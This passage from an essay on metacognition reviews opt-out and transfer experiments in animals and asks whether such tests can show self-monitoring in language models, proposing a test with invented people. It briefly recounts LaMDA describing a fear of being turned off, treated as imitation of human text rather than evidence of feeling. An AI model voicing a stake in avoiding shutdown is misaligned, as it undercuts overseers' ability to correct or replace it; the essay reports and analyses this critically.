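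On a first-order account, the simulated rat is therefore self-monitoring in the sense used here, even though conditioning taught it what to do with the signal. It does not make a second-order evaluation of its answer, and the models weaken the stronger claim that real animals do. Jozefowiez and colleagues accept that animals can judge how difficult a task is, and dispute only whether a special faculty is needed to explain this ability.

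### Hesitation, competing responses and risk

An animal can also learn to associate its own hesitation with the opt-out response, as Eaton and colleagues explain. On difficult tones, the dolphin slowed down, wavered between the paddles and swept his head from side to side. Scientific American's *Can Animals or Computers Have Metacognition?* reports that the longer he hesitated, the more likely he was to opt out, and treats this as a sign of real feelings of uncertainty. But the dolphin might have learned to press the middle paddle whenever he wavered, much as he could have learned to press it after a flash of light.

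The dolphin's wavering carries information about the present trial that the tone alone doesn't. But anyone watching from the poolside could use it too, so it is poor evidence that the dolphin had access to something private. Hampton's design largely removes this problem because the monkeys chose whether to take the test before they had any answers to waver between.

Response competition could also explain opting out. If opting out and answering are available together, and the animal is only weakly drawn to either answer, it may opt out by default, even if it has learned nothing about its errors. *Metacognition in nonhuman primates* describes two ways to test for this. Researchers can separate the responses in time, as Hampton did, or let the animal answer first and then bet on the answer. Apes, macaques and even some capuchin monkeys have expressed confidence accurately under such conditions.

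The other approach is to change the size of the reward. If response competition explains the behaviour, a better reward should draw the animal more strongly towards answering at once, so it should opt out or seek information less often. Researchers tested this by letting apes and macaques look into tubes before choosing which one held food, and neither group showed the predicted pattern. In one experiment, apes that already knew the food's location looked more often when the food was better. This result calls for caution, according to the review, because apes may simply enjoy looking at good food. Separating the responses in time gives clearer evidence against response competition.

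The philosopher Peter Carruthers and his co-authors offer an explanation that is harder to rule out. They suggest that the animal appraises the risk of each option, or feels anxious about answering, and avoids the option that feels worse, without needing to represent itself as uncertain. Making the animal choose before it sees the test doesn't rule this out, because a monkey with a faint memory could already feel anxious about the test.

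If the anxiety rises and falls with the chance of error on the current trial, it is a confidence signal. On Carruthers's account, the animal then still monitors itself but doesn't know that it is uncertain. Opt-out choices alone probably can't show whether it knows, because an anxious animal and a self-aware one would decline the same trials. Studies of monkeys with impaired brain regions offer a different kind of evidence.

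### Delayed feedback

Conditioning depends on the animal connecting an outcome with a particular stimulus and response. Smith's group tried to prevent that connection in an experiment published in 2006. A monkey completed a block of trials before receiving any of its rewards and time-outs, which then came in a different order from the trials that had earned them. It could tell roughly how well the block had gone, but not which answers had been wrong.

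The monkey had to judge whether boxes on a screen were sparsely or densely filled with dots. It still opted out selectively, and its choices did not match its error rates. It opted out about as often at a density where it was right 92% of the time as at one where it was right only 22% of the time.

A score of 22% on a two-choice task is far below chance, so the monkey had misplaced the boundary and was confidently calling many sparse boxes dense. Its opt-outs clustered around this mistaken boundary. An animal that had learned where its errors occurred would have declined the boxes it scored 22% on much more often. This is quite strong evidence that the monkey was responding to how the boxes looked to it rather than to past penalties, but only one monkey showed the pattern.

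Couchman, Coutinho and colleagues (2010), in *Beyond stimulus cues and reinforcement signals*, gave humans and monkeys delayed and reordered feedback. Both species still declined the most difficult trials when they moved to new tasks under these conditions. The researchers concluded that the monkeys' choices could reflect a higher-level monitoring process, though not necessarily full self-awareness.

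Le Pelley (2012), in *Metacognitive Monkeys or Associative Animals?*, replied by simulating the experiments with a simple reinforcement-learning model, which strengthens or weakens responses according to their outcomes. The model reproduced the main findings even though the animals had received no immediate feedback on the hardest trials.

The 2008 model from Smith's own group suggests how a learner could avoid hard trials without finding out that it gets them wrong. If each answer is strongest for the easy stimuli at its own end of the range and weakens with distance, neither will be strong in the middle, where the hard trials are. An animal that has had feedback only on easy trials could therefore opt out of the hard ones the first time it meets them. Such a learner could also misplace the boundary, as the 2006 monkey did, if rewards at one end of the range had affected it more than rewards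 at the other. That assumption is convenient, though, and would need its own evidence.

### Where the exchange stands

Delayed feedback rules out the simplest conditioning explanation, in which an animal avoids each hard stimulus because it has lost food through errors on that stimulus. It does not rule out generalisation from easier stimuli, so Le Pelley's reply refutes the claim that the behaviour in these experiments requires metacognition. However, a successful simulation shows only that conditioning could produce the behaviour. The monkeys may have learned differently, and a model with several adjustable strengths can fit many patterns of behaviour.

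Researchers still interpret the evidence differently. Crystal and Foote (2009), in *Metacognition in animals*, argued that low-level processes could explain the results of existing opt-out experiments, including their own with rats. The 2024 primate review reports a consensus that simple associative learning cannot fully explain how nonhuman primates behave. That conclusion draws on many kinds of experiment, however, and the review notes that no single design rules out all other explanations.

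Jozefowiez and colleagues object to the strategy of eliminating simple models one at a time. In their view, a failed conditioning model is no evidence for metacognition, because someone may develop a better conditioning model. They want researchers to build a model that includes metacognition and show that it fits the data better. That is a fair demand of anyone who claims a second-order process. It is less of a problem for the more modest claim of first-order self-monitoring, since Jozefowiez and colleagues' own model already contains the internal signal that such self-monitoring requires.

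The best opt-out evidence for that modest claim is higher accuracy on the trials an animal chooses to take, when difficulty is constant and the choice comes before the test. Delaying feedback strengthens the evidence less than it first appears to, because animals can generalize a response learned on easy stimuli to hard ones of the same kind. They would be much less able to do so if a new task used entirely different stimuli, so researchers turned to transfer tests.

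## Transfer experiments with animals

In a transfer test, an experimenter teaches an animal to opt out on one task and then offers it the same response on a task with different stimuli. An animal that has learned to opt out when it is uncertain can do so on the new task immediately, whereas one that has only learned to avoid particular stimuli should opt out more or less at random until it learns which of the new ones to avoid.

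Hampton (2009), in *Multiple demonstrations of metacognition in nonhumans*, applies this reasoning to the dolphin Natua, who had learned to cancel trials with tones just under 2100 Hz. Suppose the task moved up in pitch, with one paddle correct for 3100 Hz and the other for anything from 2200 to 3099 Hz. If Natua had been responding to his own uncertainty, he would cancel trials with tones just under 3100 Hz. If he had learned to avoid a band of frequencies, he would have to discover the new band by trial and error.

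A successful transfer rules out different explanations depending on what the experimenter changes. Transfer to new stimuli rules out a learned response to the old ones. Transfer to a new kind of judgement, such as from comparing sizes to remembering pictures, also rules out reliance on visible signs of difficulty shared by the perceptual tasks. Transfer to a new way of responding, such as asking for a hint instead of placing a small bet, would rule out a habit tied to one button or icon.

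### Why the first trials matter most

Right answers earn food on the new task too, so the animal can learn from each trial which stimuli to avoid, and it can learn quickly. Suppose a right answer is worth 1 and opting out is worth 0.5, and that on the hardest trials the animal chooses blindly among four options and is right a quarter of the time. It starts out expecting 0.9 from answering, and each trial moves this expectation a tenth of the way towards the reward received. On average, the expectation drops below 0.5 after ten hard trials. From then on the animal opts out of hard trials, as an uncertain animal would have done from the start.

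A session of a hundred or more trials can make quick learning look like transfer. The earliest trials distinguish the two, but they are few and their results are noisy.

Washburn, Smith and Shields (2006), in *Rhesus monkeys (Macaca mulatta) immediately generalize the uncertain response*, tested four rhesus monkeys on two-choice discrimination learning. In this task, a monkey sees a series of new object pairs, and one object in each pair always earns a reward. The monkey can only guess on the first trial with each pair, but it can learn from the outcome which object to pick from then on. The four monkeys already knew the task and had learned an "uncertain" response elsewhere. Without further training, they used the response significantly less often on trials where they might know the answer. They did the same on a second familiar task, matching a picture to its mirror image.

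This is good evidence against a learned aversion to particular stimuli. It is weaker evidence against response competition, because the monkey has not yet been rewarded for choosing either object in a new pair and, according to Hampton, the experiment offered the opt-out response and the answers at the same time.

### New stimuli and new conditions

Hampton's 2001 experiment on monkeys' memory for pictures included transfer tests. The pictures changed every day. On occasional trials Hampton also showed no picture, so the monkeys had nothing to remember when they chose whether to take the test. They overwhelmingly declined on these trials.

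Templer (2009) explains in *Memory Monitoring in Rhesus Monkeys (Macaca mulatta)* that a noise or a bout of grooming during the delay could disrupt a monkey's memory, and the monkey could learn to decline after such events without consulting its memory. These cues can't explain why the monkeys declined trials with no picture, because pictures were omitted at random and there was no reason to expect more noise or grooming on those trials. But a trial without a picture is also unusual, so a monkey that declined whenever something unusual happened would have behaved the same way.

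Templer's own experiments help with this problem. Six rhesus monkeys had to remember which of four places held a piece of food, and on some trials they could decline the test for a less preferred but certain reward. They were more accurate when they had that option. Templer then changed the task in three ways. Two changes weakened the monkeys' memory and one strengthened it, and the monkeys still declined tests appropriately. A monkey reacting to the oddity of a changed task should have declined more often after all three changes.

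Templer and Hampton published this work in 2012 as *Rhesus monkeys (Macaca mulatta) show robust evidence for memory awareness*. The evidence looks strong against an explanation based on learned cues, but weaker against one based on response competition. The monkeys could decline while the four hiding places were in front of them, so a stronger memory would have made them decline less often simply by drawing them more strongly to one of the places.

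The largest of these experiments showed the weakest transfer. Brown (2015), in *Rhesus monkeys generalize metacognitive responding across perceptual and memory tasks*, trained twelve rhesus monkeys to find a circle of a fixed size among three others. The other three always matched one another, and at the hardest of five difficulty levels they also matched the target. A right answer earned two food pellets and declining earned one, so declining earned more on average whenever the chance of being right was below a half.

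Eight monkeys learned to decline mostly hard trials after at least 20 sessions of 180 trials each, but four never did. Even the eight were no more accurate on trials they chose to take than on forced trials of the same difficulty, so they did not show the best sign of self-monitoring. Brown suggests that the difference between difficulty levels was a far more obvious cue than any variation within a level.

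The monkeys next learned to pick out a square by its brightness. They first trained without the decline option so that they understood the task before the transfer test began. A later test used arcs of different lengths. The table gives p-values, the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no real effect. Researchers usually want a value below 0.05.

| | Circle size (trained) | Brightness (first session) | Arc length (first session) |
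|---|---|---|---|
| Monkeys | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| Declining varied across the five levels | p < 0.01 | p = 0.08 | p = 0.06 |
| More declining on the hardest level than on the easiest | p < 0.01 | p = 0.13 | p < 0.05 |
| Overall accuracy differed between chosen and forced trials | p < 0.05 | p = 0.09 | p = 0.22 |

Two monkeys declined every brightness trial they could, which may have been a reaction to seeing the option in a new setting. The relation between difficulty and declining becomes significant if these two are left out, but excluding animals after seeing how they behaved is not a strong basis for a conclusion. Brown describes the result as ambiguous. Each figure also covers a whole session, with 36 trials at each level, so the monkeys had more than enough trials for the quick learning described above.

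Transfer seemed to improve from brightness to arcs, and Brown thinks the monkeys may need to encounter the decline response in several settings before they can use it freely. But by then they had practised declining on both size and brightness, so they might have been learning a more general public cue: four shapes that look alike mean a likely error. Falcone, Bevacqua and colleagues (2013), in *Transfer of the Nonmatch-to-Goal rule in Monkeys across Cognitive Domains*, cite many experiments in which primates applied a same-or-different rule to new stimuli, so learning such a cue is well within a monkey's abilities.

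### A new kind of judgement

Memory tests remove that cue, because nothing on the screen shows how well the monkey remembers. Kornell, Son and Terrace (2007), in *Transfer of Metacognitive Skills and Hint Seeking in Monkeys*, first taught rhesus monkeys to bet on their answers in perceptual tasks, such as judging size, and then tested them on memory. A monkey saw six pictures one after another, then nine together, and had to touch the one it had seen before. Before finding out whether it was right, it bet tokens that could be exchanged for food. A high bet won three tokens after a right answer and lost three after a wrong one, while a low bet always won one.

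If p is the chance that the answer is right, then

average value of a high bet = 3p − 3(1 − p) = 6p − 3

A high bet has a better expected payoff than the single sure token only when p, the probability that the answer is right, is above two-thirds. A monkey that can tell its right answers from its wrong ones should therefore bet high on the right ones and low on the rest. The monkeys bet high more often after right answers than after wrong ones, even though they had learned to bet while doing a quite different kind of task. They also placed the bet after answering, so the two responses did not compete.

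Brown's monkeys were also tested on memory, after a further perceptual task with rotated shapes. In one experiment they could decline while the test pictures were on the screen. In the last, they had to decide whether to decline before the pictures appeared, and they still declined more often on harder trials. Brown calls the results as a whole "provisional evidence" that monkeys may use a private signal common to many tasks. But the monkeys had used the decline icon for thousands of trials before the last experiment, including memory trials, so it mainly tested whether they could cope with the new timing.

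Hampton's later assessment of this work and the other transfer studies is that monkeys generalise metacognitive skill to other domains "at least weakly", which seems about right. Kornell and colleagues provide the clearest case of transfer from perception to memory, but Brown's results give reason not to expect it in every monkey.

### A new way of responding

An experimenter can't tell a monkey what a new button does, so the monkey has to learn by pressing it, which is already training.

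In the hint experiment by Kornell and colleagues, monkeys learned to request hints on problems they would otherwise have had to solve by trial and error. Requesting a hint uses metacognition differently from betting, since a hint changes what the monkey knows. But the monkeys had to learn to ask, so the experiment doesn't establish that a skill acquired through betting carried over to hints.

Six of Brown's twelve monkeys had been in an earlier experiment with real food and a decline option. Brown then trained all twelve on the touchscreen icon, so the experiment can't show how much of the six monkeys' earlier skill carried over to the new response.

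Researchers can avoid the training by using a behavior that animals already show. In one field experiment described in *Metacognition in nonhuman primates*, Rosati and Santos gave wild rhesus macaques a single trial each with two opaque tubes arranged in a V. Monkeys that had seen which tube held the food tended to go straight to it, while those that had not tended to go first to the point of the V, where they could look into both tubes. With only one trial each, the monkeys could not have learned this behavior during the experiment. Response competition could still explain the result, because a monkey that knows where the food is may skip the point of the V only because it is more strongly drawn to the food.

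### What else could carry over

Hampton sorts the possible explanations into four classes. An animal may respond to cues in the task or its surroundings, such as the pitch of a tone or the length of a delay. It may respond to its own behaviour, such as wavering or being slow. It may opt out by default, through response competition. Or it may use introspection, which Hampton defines as privileged access to its own cognitive states. He argues that researchers can probably conclude that an animal is introspecting only by ruling out the other explanations, and he judges five sets of experiments as follows.

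| Experiment | Cues in the task | The animal's own behaviour | Response competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natua and the tones | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Rats and the length of sounds | Possible | Unlikely | Ruled out |
| Monkeys choosing before a memory test | Ruled out | Unlikely | Ruled out |
| Monkeys and apes looking into tubes | Unlikely | Unlikely | Possible |
| Monkeys betting after an answer | Ruled out | Possible | Ruled out |

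Introspection remains possible in all five, and the only experiment in which Hampton finds no other explanation at all likely is his own.

The last row matters most for transfer. Kornell's monkeys were slower on answers that turned out to be wrong, and they placed small bets after slow answers. Slowness is associated with error in both perception and memory tasks. A monkey that had learned "bet low when I have been slow" on one task would therefore do well on the other from the first trial, so successful transfer does not rule out the possibility that the monkeys were following this rule.

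Some monkeys evidently don't need to judge their confidence by how long they hesitated. Cai, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Time-sensitive prefrontal involvement in associating confidence with task performance illustrates metacognitive introspection*, measured a monkey's confidence by how long it would wait for a possible reward. Waiting time was related to response time only when the researchers disrupted part of the prefrontal cortex, as though the monkeys relied on their own slowness once they had lost a better source of information. This makes the hesitation rule less plausible as a general explanation, but it can't establish what Kornell's monkeys were doing fifteen years earlier.

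Clarity is another cue that tasks can share. In an experiment by Ferrigno and colleagues, described in the primate review, the contrast of the pictures changed monkeys' confidence in their answers but not their accuracy. People make similar mistakes, and the review treats such illusions as evidence of metacognition. They also show how a monkey could pass a transfer test by following a rule that anyone looking at the screen could apply. Clear pictures are usually easier, so betting high on them would often work on a new task.

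Animals can also immediately transfer rules that have nothing to do with uncertainty. Falcone and colleagues taught two monkeys to choose whichever object they had not chosen on the previous trial. When the researchers made location matter instead of the object, both monkeys applied the rule to locations within the first session. So a transfer test can show that an animal has learned something more abstract than a list of stimuli to avoid, but further controls are needed to show that the animal is responding to its own uncertainty.

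One such control changes the animal's state but keeps the task the same. According to the primate review, Washburn and others disrupted a monkey's memory with magnetic pulses to the brain, and the monkey still used the opt-out response properly. External cues can't explain this, although the result comes from one animal.

### What a failure to transfer means

Primates often fail to apply what they know to a new problem, even when no metacognition is involved. Falcone and colleagues describe a capuchin monkey that had learned to get food past a trap but could not do it once the experimenters turned the trap upside down. Four species of great ape also failed to transfer their knowledge from one trap problem to another. The apes may not have grasped the underlying principle, or they may have grasped it without noticing that the two problems were alike.

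An animal's failure to transfer an opt-out response is ambiguous in the same way. The animal might know that it is uncertain but not realise that the icon on the screen still lets it decline the trial. Preliminary training ensured that Brown's monkeys understood the brightness task, but teaching them that the decline icon also applied there would have spoiled the test.

Monitoring could also be specific to each kind of task. The primate review reports that monkeys in Cai's experiments judged themselves more consistently within perception or within memory than across the two, and that researchers suspect something similar in people. If a monkey has one signal for how clearly it saw something and another for how well it remembers, learning to use the first would not teach it to use the second. The monkey could then monitor itself well on both tasks and still fail to transfer. Successful transfer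 is more informative, provided the experimenter has controlled for hesitation and the other shared cues.

### Testing seven explanations together

Most of these experiments address one or two rival explanations and leave others open. In *Evaluation of seven hypotheses for metamemory performance in rhesus monkeys*, Basile, Schroeder and colleagues (2015) tested memory monitoring against the six rival explanations of why rhesus monkeys look for information when they don't have it and act at once when they do. According to the primate review, the researchers ruled out all six and concluded that monkeys can use the strength of a memory as a cue.

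This is probably the best evidence that rhesus monkeys monitor their memory, because it doesn't depend on a single control. It still works by ruling out other explanations, so someone may yet think of an eighth, and it supports only first-order self-monitoring.

### Apes, macaques and capuchins

The 2024 review rates the evidence for each species. It rates the evidence "high" if the species succeeded on several kinds of test with suitable controls, and "moderate" if results were mixed or the species succeeded on only one kind of test.

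Chimpanzees, orangutans and gorillas get a high rating. Much of the evidence comes from tests where they look into tubes and under cups. When the experimenters made looking more effortful, apes cut down on unnecessary looks but kept up the necessary ones, which a fixed habit of searching would not produce. The opt-out results are weaker. Orangutans and gorillas could hunt for two hidden grapes or take one certain grape, and they tended to take the certain one when they lacked information. But when they had to decide before the memory test, only one animal in each experiment showed this pattern. In another test, chimpanzees had to leave the computer and walk to the food dispenser before learning whether they were right, and they made the walk more often after right answers. Bonobos get a moderate rating because researchers have tested them only on the tubes.

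Rhesus macaques also get a high rating, and nearly all the evidence for transfer of an opt-out or betting response comes from them. Japanese and lion-tailed macaques have so far done only tube tasks and get a moderate rating. According to the review, researchers generally agree that great apes and some macaques can monitor and control some of their cognitive processes, but still disagree about whether to call this metacognition.

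Tufted capuchins also rate as moderate, but in their case because researchers have tested them in several ways and found conflicting results. In one experiment they judged how densely dots filled a box. They readily used a rewarded "intermediate" response for boxes in the middle of the range, but hardly ever used an "uncertain" response, even when errors brought penalties. They have also looked into transparent tubes, and into bent tubes where they could never see the food. When they do learn to use an uncertain response, they transfer it to other tests only to a limited extent.

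Capuchins may still be able to monitor themselves, even though they rarely opt out. They tolerate risk unusually well, and a capuchin that could tell its good answers from its bad ones but didn't mind gambling would also rarely opt out. Capuchins opted out more, though still not often, when experimenters changed the rewards for each choice.

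## Whether transfer tests are valid for language models

When researchers conclude that an animal monitors itself because its opt-out response carried over to a new task, they rely on four premises.

1. The experimenter knows the training history, and so knows that the task is new.
2. The new task shares no usable external cue with the old one.
3. The response means nothing to the subject beyond what it learned in training.
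4. No broad habit would produce the same behaviour.

If all four hold, the animal has little to go on except its own state. None holds perfectly even for monkeys, as the earlier experiments showed, but a careful laboratory can get close. Language models need separate treatment because they adapt to new tasks so readily. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a framework for assessing whether AI systems are conscious, lists flexible transfer among the things current models already show. The list describes what might satisfy a strict behaviourist, who would not ask what produced the behaviour. Researchers testing for self-monitoring do need to know what produced it.

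### What the experimenter knows about training

Brown knew which six of the twelve monkeys had met a decline option before. For most language models, nobody can say what they have met before, because they were trained on a large share of everything people have written and their developers seldom publish the text. Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, argues that this makes the models unusually bad subjects for self-report. A model that has stored many introspective passages in compressed form can produce one that suits the question and sounds like introspection.

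Nearly every task that an experimenter can describe in words resembles something in the training text. Suppose researchers train a model to decline hard multiplication problems and then test it on trivia, much as Kornell and colleagues moved their monkeys from judging size to remembering pictures. The training text already includes quiz shows, contestants who pass, and advice on when to leave an exam question blank. Even if the fine-tuning included no trivia, the model might decline questions because people in that situation do.

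The way people talk about uncertainty adds to the problem, because they express doubt about particular subjects. Park and colleagues give the example of text in which "Do you know the capital of the US?" is followed by "Yes". From enough such pairs, a model could learn to claim knowledge of whatever people usually claim to know.

Published test designs are in the training text too. A model that recognises an opt-out experiment may also have been trained on text saying that subjects who decline the hard trials count as metacognitive. I think this matters less than it seems to. A model can learn from the design that it should decline the questions it would get wrong, which a monkey has to learn from rewards, but it can't learn from the design which questions those are.

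Reusing public questions is a greater threat to the test's validity. The training text may contain the answers, along with remarks about which questions people tend to get wrong, so the model could have a stored estimate of how hard the test questions are. Writing new questions removes most of this problem. Using a model with public training data, such as OLMo, also helps because researchers can search the data for the test questions, although they can easily miss paraphrases.

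### Cues in the wording of a question

Written questions, unlike the monkeys' memory tests, nearly always have visible signs of difficulty. A reader can tell that "Who wrote *Hamlet*?" is easier than "Who wrote the libretto for the 1868 opera *Hamlet*?", and the same general sense of what people find hard works for geography, chemistry and law. Changing the subject therefore doesn't remove these signs. A model could learn to decline whatever most people would find difficult and apply that rule to almost any written task.

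Researchers can try to remove such cues statistically. In the games described in the next section, Ackerman controlled for topic, rated difficulty, question length and the share of characters that were not letters. Ackerman also had some models estimate what percentage of college-educated people would know each answer, and controlled for that estimate too. This is a clever addition because it accounts for how hard the model judges each question to be for people. Still, statistical controls remove only the cues that researchers think to measure, and only as well as they measure them.

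Cues can also survive when the answers seem to be available only to the model. Singh and colleagues re-examined experiments in which models predicted labels that researchers had computed from the models' internal activations. Simple classifiers could predict many of these labels from the input words alone.

Requiring a model to ignore external cues altogether would be too strict. *Metacognition in nonhuman primates* points out that people may use external cues when they judge their own knowledge, so an animal's use of them doesn't automatically rule out metacognition. A transfer test for language models needs questions on which the cues are useless, so that any success must come from something else.

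### Responses that already have a meaning

A decline icon means nothing to a monkey at first, but a language model has learned what "pass", "I'm not sure" and "I don't know" mean before the experiment starts, from a vast number of human examples that include the kinds of question people say them about.

Park and colleagues tested transfer to a new response of this sort. They replaced the yes-or-no question from training with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model did not know the answer. Qwen2.5 3B's choice between answering and refusing matched its accuracy on 78% of questions, up from 60% before the training. The training had not included this format, so the model had learned something more general than when to print "yes". But "I don't know" was already a familiar phrase, so the same gain with a meaningless symbol would have been stronger evidence.

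Teaching a model to use a meaningless symbol tends to give the symbol a meaning. If the experimenter teaches it through rewards, the model may learn which stimuli to avoid. If the experimenter writes "print # when you are unsure", then # becomes another way of saying "I'm not sure". A better instruction gives only the payoffs: a right answer scores 1 point, a wrong answer 0, and # half a point. The model can work out that it should print # when its chance of being right is below a half, but this rule does not specify which questions meet that condition.

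Instructions also solve the problem of quick relearning, which makes all but the earliest trials of an animal transfer test hard to interpret. A language model with fixed weights learns nothing from one conversation to the next, so an experimenter can ask each question in a fresh conversation without feedback, and every question is then a first trial.

### Habits that spread

A habit can transfer just as a skill can. For example, the models that Dai and Wang tested still tended to report multiples of five on an unfamiliar confidence scale.

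Suppose post-training rewards a model for hedging when people ask about drug doses. The model might learn to hedge on all medical questions, or on any question where a mistake could hurt someone. In the second case, if researchers then gave it new questions about house wiring and the history of lamps, it would decline many of the wiring questions without any training on them. If the model were also worse at wiring, it would pass the transfer test.

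If a model habitually hedges on medicine, easy medical questions and hard questions on harmless topics would expose the habit. "Which organ pumps blood around the body?" is medical and very easy, while "Who was the village chess champion in 1931?" is harmless and very hard. A model following the habit would decline the first and answer the second, while a model monitoring itself would do the opposite. This works well for any habit the experimenter suspects, but post-training can leave a model with habits nobody suspects, and no list of special questions will cover them all.

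### The gaming problem

Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch named the general worry about human text "the gaming problem" in an essay on sentience (the capacity to feel) carried by York University's YFile (2023). In 2022 the Google engineer Blake Lemoine leaked a conversation in which LaMDA, a language model, described a deep fear of being turned off. Those words would be evidence of fear if a person said them, but Andrews and Birch argue that they are not evidence in LaMDA's case, because its training data are full of information about which descriptions of feelings people believe, and it is designed to produce similar text.

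Gaming in this sense requires no intention to deceive and isn't limited to words. Researchers at Imperial College London built a robotic patient that converts pressure into pained facial expressions, so that trainee doctors can learn how hard to press. The robot's expressions are not evidence that it feels pain, although the same expressions would be good evidence of pain in a person.

Octopuses and crabs have never drawn on human data about what people find persuasive, so when one of these animals shows many different markers of sentience, Andrews and Birch think the best explanation is that it is sentient. A machine could show the same markers because people had written about them. Andrews and Birch conclude that tests for AI should look for deep features of a system's architecture, such as the kinds of computation it performs, and accept that we cannot yet tell from theories of consciousness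 which features to look for.

One way around the problem is to keep text about the trait being tested out of the training data. The philosopher Susan Schneider proposed this for a test that asks an AI system increasingly demanding questions about inner experience. *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* (2024) explains why this may never work for language models. A model would presumably need to have seen talk of consciousness to understand the test, but then it might be repeating what it had seen. David Chalmers, in *Could a Large Language Model be Conscious?* (2023), asks whether anyone can build a language model that describes consciousness without training on anything close to the subject. Removing talk of uncertainty would be even harder, because people express doubt when writing about every subject.

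Another reply is that some systems will pass the test for the wrong reason, but that we can take into account what their developers trained them to do. Scientists usually give a theory more credit for predicting a new fact than for fitting a fact it was built to fit. Similarly, a pass is little evidence if developers trained the system to pass that particular test, but the test could still be informative about other systems. I find this a convincing defence of behavioural tests in general. It helps less with language models, because training on human conversation is close to training for any test that consists of talking like a human.

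Confidence reports allow a better reply because they can be checked. Lemoine could judge LaMDA's fear only by how plausible it sounded. If a model says it is 60% sure that David Soul comes from Chicago, anyone can look up the answer, and over many questions the model scores well only if its reports distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. Human text written before the model existed contains no list of the model's mistakes. It does contain public cues, and writing about earlier models may supply some track-record knowledge, such as that language models often miscount letters. To game a confidence test, a model would have to rely on sources like these, and researchers can measure how much they help. *On Birch's "AI Consciousness"*, a response to a later manifesto by Birch, takes a similar position on consciousness, agreeing that gaming threatens behavioural evidence but suggesting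 there may be a solution that preserves the evidence's value.

An answer key establishes that a confidence report is accurate, not that it came from self-monitoring. Research on AI sentience has a similar gap. *From cacophony to hierarchy* notes that researchers need to calibrate behavioural indicators against known cases, and that there is no confirmed case of a conscious AI system. For confidence reports, researchers could partly fill the gap by building a known case of trained habit. They could train a model to decline questions purely by topic and then give it the transfer test. If that model passed, the test would be invalid.

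### Why a model might fail to transfer

A model that answers every question in a new task may still have a good confidence signal. It might have misread the prompt, for example by treating the opt-out symbol as one of the possible answers. To check, an experimenter could ask the model for a number the experimenter has just drawn at random, and then for a number printed in the prompt. A model that understands the rules will decline the first question and answer the second. Declining the first doesn't require self-monitoring, because anyone can see that it is unanswerable. The check resembles Hampton's trials without a picture, but here it would show only that the model understands the task.

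Post-training can also bias a model towards answering. Ackerman found that some models were very reluctant to hand a question to a teammate, even when every answer they had seen from the teammate was correct. Other models have the opposite bias. Before Park and colleagues trained it, Llama3.2 3B answered 54% of trivia questions correctly but claimed to know the answers to only 15%.

Researchers can get around a general bias by looking at the probabilities behind the printed reply. Park and colleagues use

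confidence = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

where P(yes) and P(no) are the probabilities that the model gives to the two replies. Before its training, Qwen2.5 3B said "yes" to only 18% of questions, but its AUROC calculated from these probabilities was 0.60. That is weak discrimination, though not zero, and a general preference for "no" does not by itself lower the score.

A third cause of failure is a poor mapping from the signal to the response. Suppose opting out earns half a point on four-option questions, and a model that should opt out whenever its chance of being right is below 50% does so only below 20%. A blind guess is right 25% of the time, so the model never opts out. An experimenter would see no transfer, although the model's signal might be perfect. Gradually raising the reward for opting out would help, because a model with a usable signal should first opt out of the questions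 it would get wrong.

For these reasons, a failed transfer test is weak evidence that a model has no confidence signal. It is better evidence that the model doesn't use such a signal under the test's instructions, which may be what a user needs to know.

### A repaired test with invented people

The following design illustrates how to repair the transfer test. It leaves all the text about uncertainty in the model's training data, but makes that text useless by randomly choosing which answers the model learns.

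The experimenter invents 400 people, names them with a single random generator, and gives each an occupation and a birthplace in one of 20 invented towns. The experimenter then fine-tunes a model on everyone's occupation but on the birthplaces of only a random 200, the taught group. Each name appears equally often, so a name's familiarity doesn't indicate whether the model has learned that person's birthplace.

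The model then practises opting out on multiplication problems. It prints one arbitrary symbol to take a problem and another to decline it for half a point. The experimenter then freezes the weights. Every test question has the form "Where was Orlen Tavish born?" and comes in a fresh conversation with no feedback. The model must print one of the two symbols before it answers, which reduces response competition as Hampton's early choice did. In separate conversations, the model has to answer all 400 questions so the experimenter can see which ones it gets right.

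An outside predictor, such as a copy of the model from before the fine-tuning, receives the same instructions and questions. The experimenter also shows it which answers were right for half of the questions, so that it can find any pattern in the names, and asks it to predict the rest. The experimenter chose the people in the taught group at random, so the predictor's AUROC should be close to 0.5.

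| Result | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| The outside predictor does clearly better than chance | The wording contains a cue, so the model's choices are not yet evidence of anything private |
| The model takes nearly every question, or declines nearly every one | A general habit, a misread prompt or a poor mapping; the probabilities behind the symbols may still contain a signal |
| The model takes some questions and declines others, but treats the two groups alike | Its choices do not use what it learned about the birthplaces |
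| The model takes questions about the taught group and declines the rest, but within the taught group its choices are unrelated to its errors | It has information that the outside predictor lacks, perhaps only a record of which facts it learned |
| Within the taught group, the model also declines more of the questions it gets wrong | It uses a signal tied to its answer on that question |

Researchers who look only at an overall score can easily confuse the last two results. Suppose the model gets 160 of the 200 taught birthplaces right and, by luck, 10 of the other 200. If it takes every question about the taught group and declines every other question, its AUROC is 0.88. It could reach that score using only whether it had learned a birthplace for each person, and its AUROC within the taught group would be 0.5.

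That would still be an impressive result, since nobody could match it just by reading the questions. It would show privileged access, but the model could be relying on stored knowledge of its training rather than checking its current state. Evidence of self-monitoring must come from the taught group alone. With 160 right answers and 40 wrong ones, an AUROC at chance has a standard error of about 0.05, so a score of 0.60 would be only just convincing. However, invented people are easy to generate, and using 1,600 of them would halve the error.

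Success would support first-order self-monitoring but leave open whether the model also separately evaluates its answers. It would also apply only where public cues are useless. When the same model tells a user that it is 70% sure about a drug interaction, it has plenty of public cues and might use those instead of self-monitoring.

### Published experiments that come close

Singh and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment by Plunkett and others that also relied on randomness. The researchers fine-tuned models to make choices using randomly generated weights for different features, and the models then reported those weights accurately. Someone reading the questions could not have worked out the weights. However, Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that the reports might come from stored self-knowledge rather than monitoring at the time of the report. The experiment also concerned how the models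 made decisions, not whether their answers were right.

Park and colleagues come closest to the design with invented people. They used FictionalQA, a set of questions and answers about fictional events, which its makers released in June 2025. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 1.5B on half of the questions and answers, which raised its accuracy from 1% to 52%. Then they trained it to report whether it knew the answers to real trivia questions, and asked it to do the same for questions about the fictional events. They had never trained it to report its knowledge of those events.

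Type 2 d', the measure of discrimination, was 0.20 after the model had learned the fictional facts and 0.65 after the trivia training. At first the model could barely report which of these facts it had learned, but practice with real trivia improved its reports about the invented events. The real-world fame of a topic can't explain this improvement, so the result is better evidence than a transfer from one set of ordinary questions to another.

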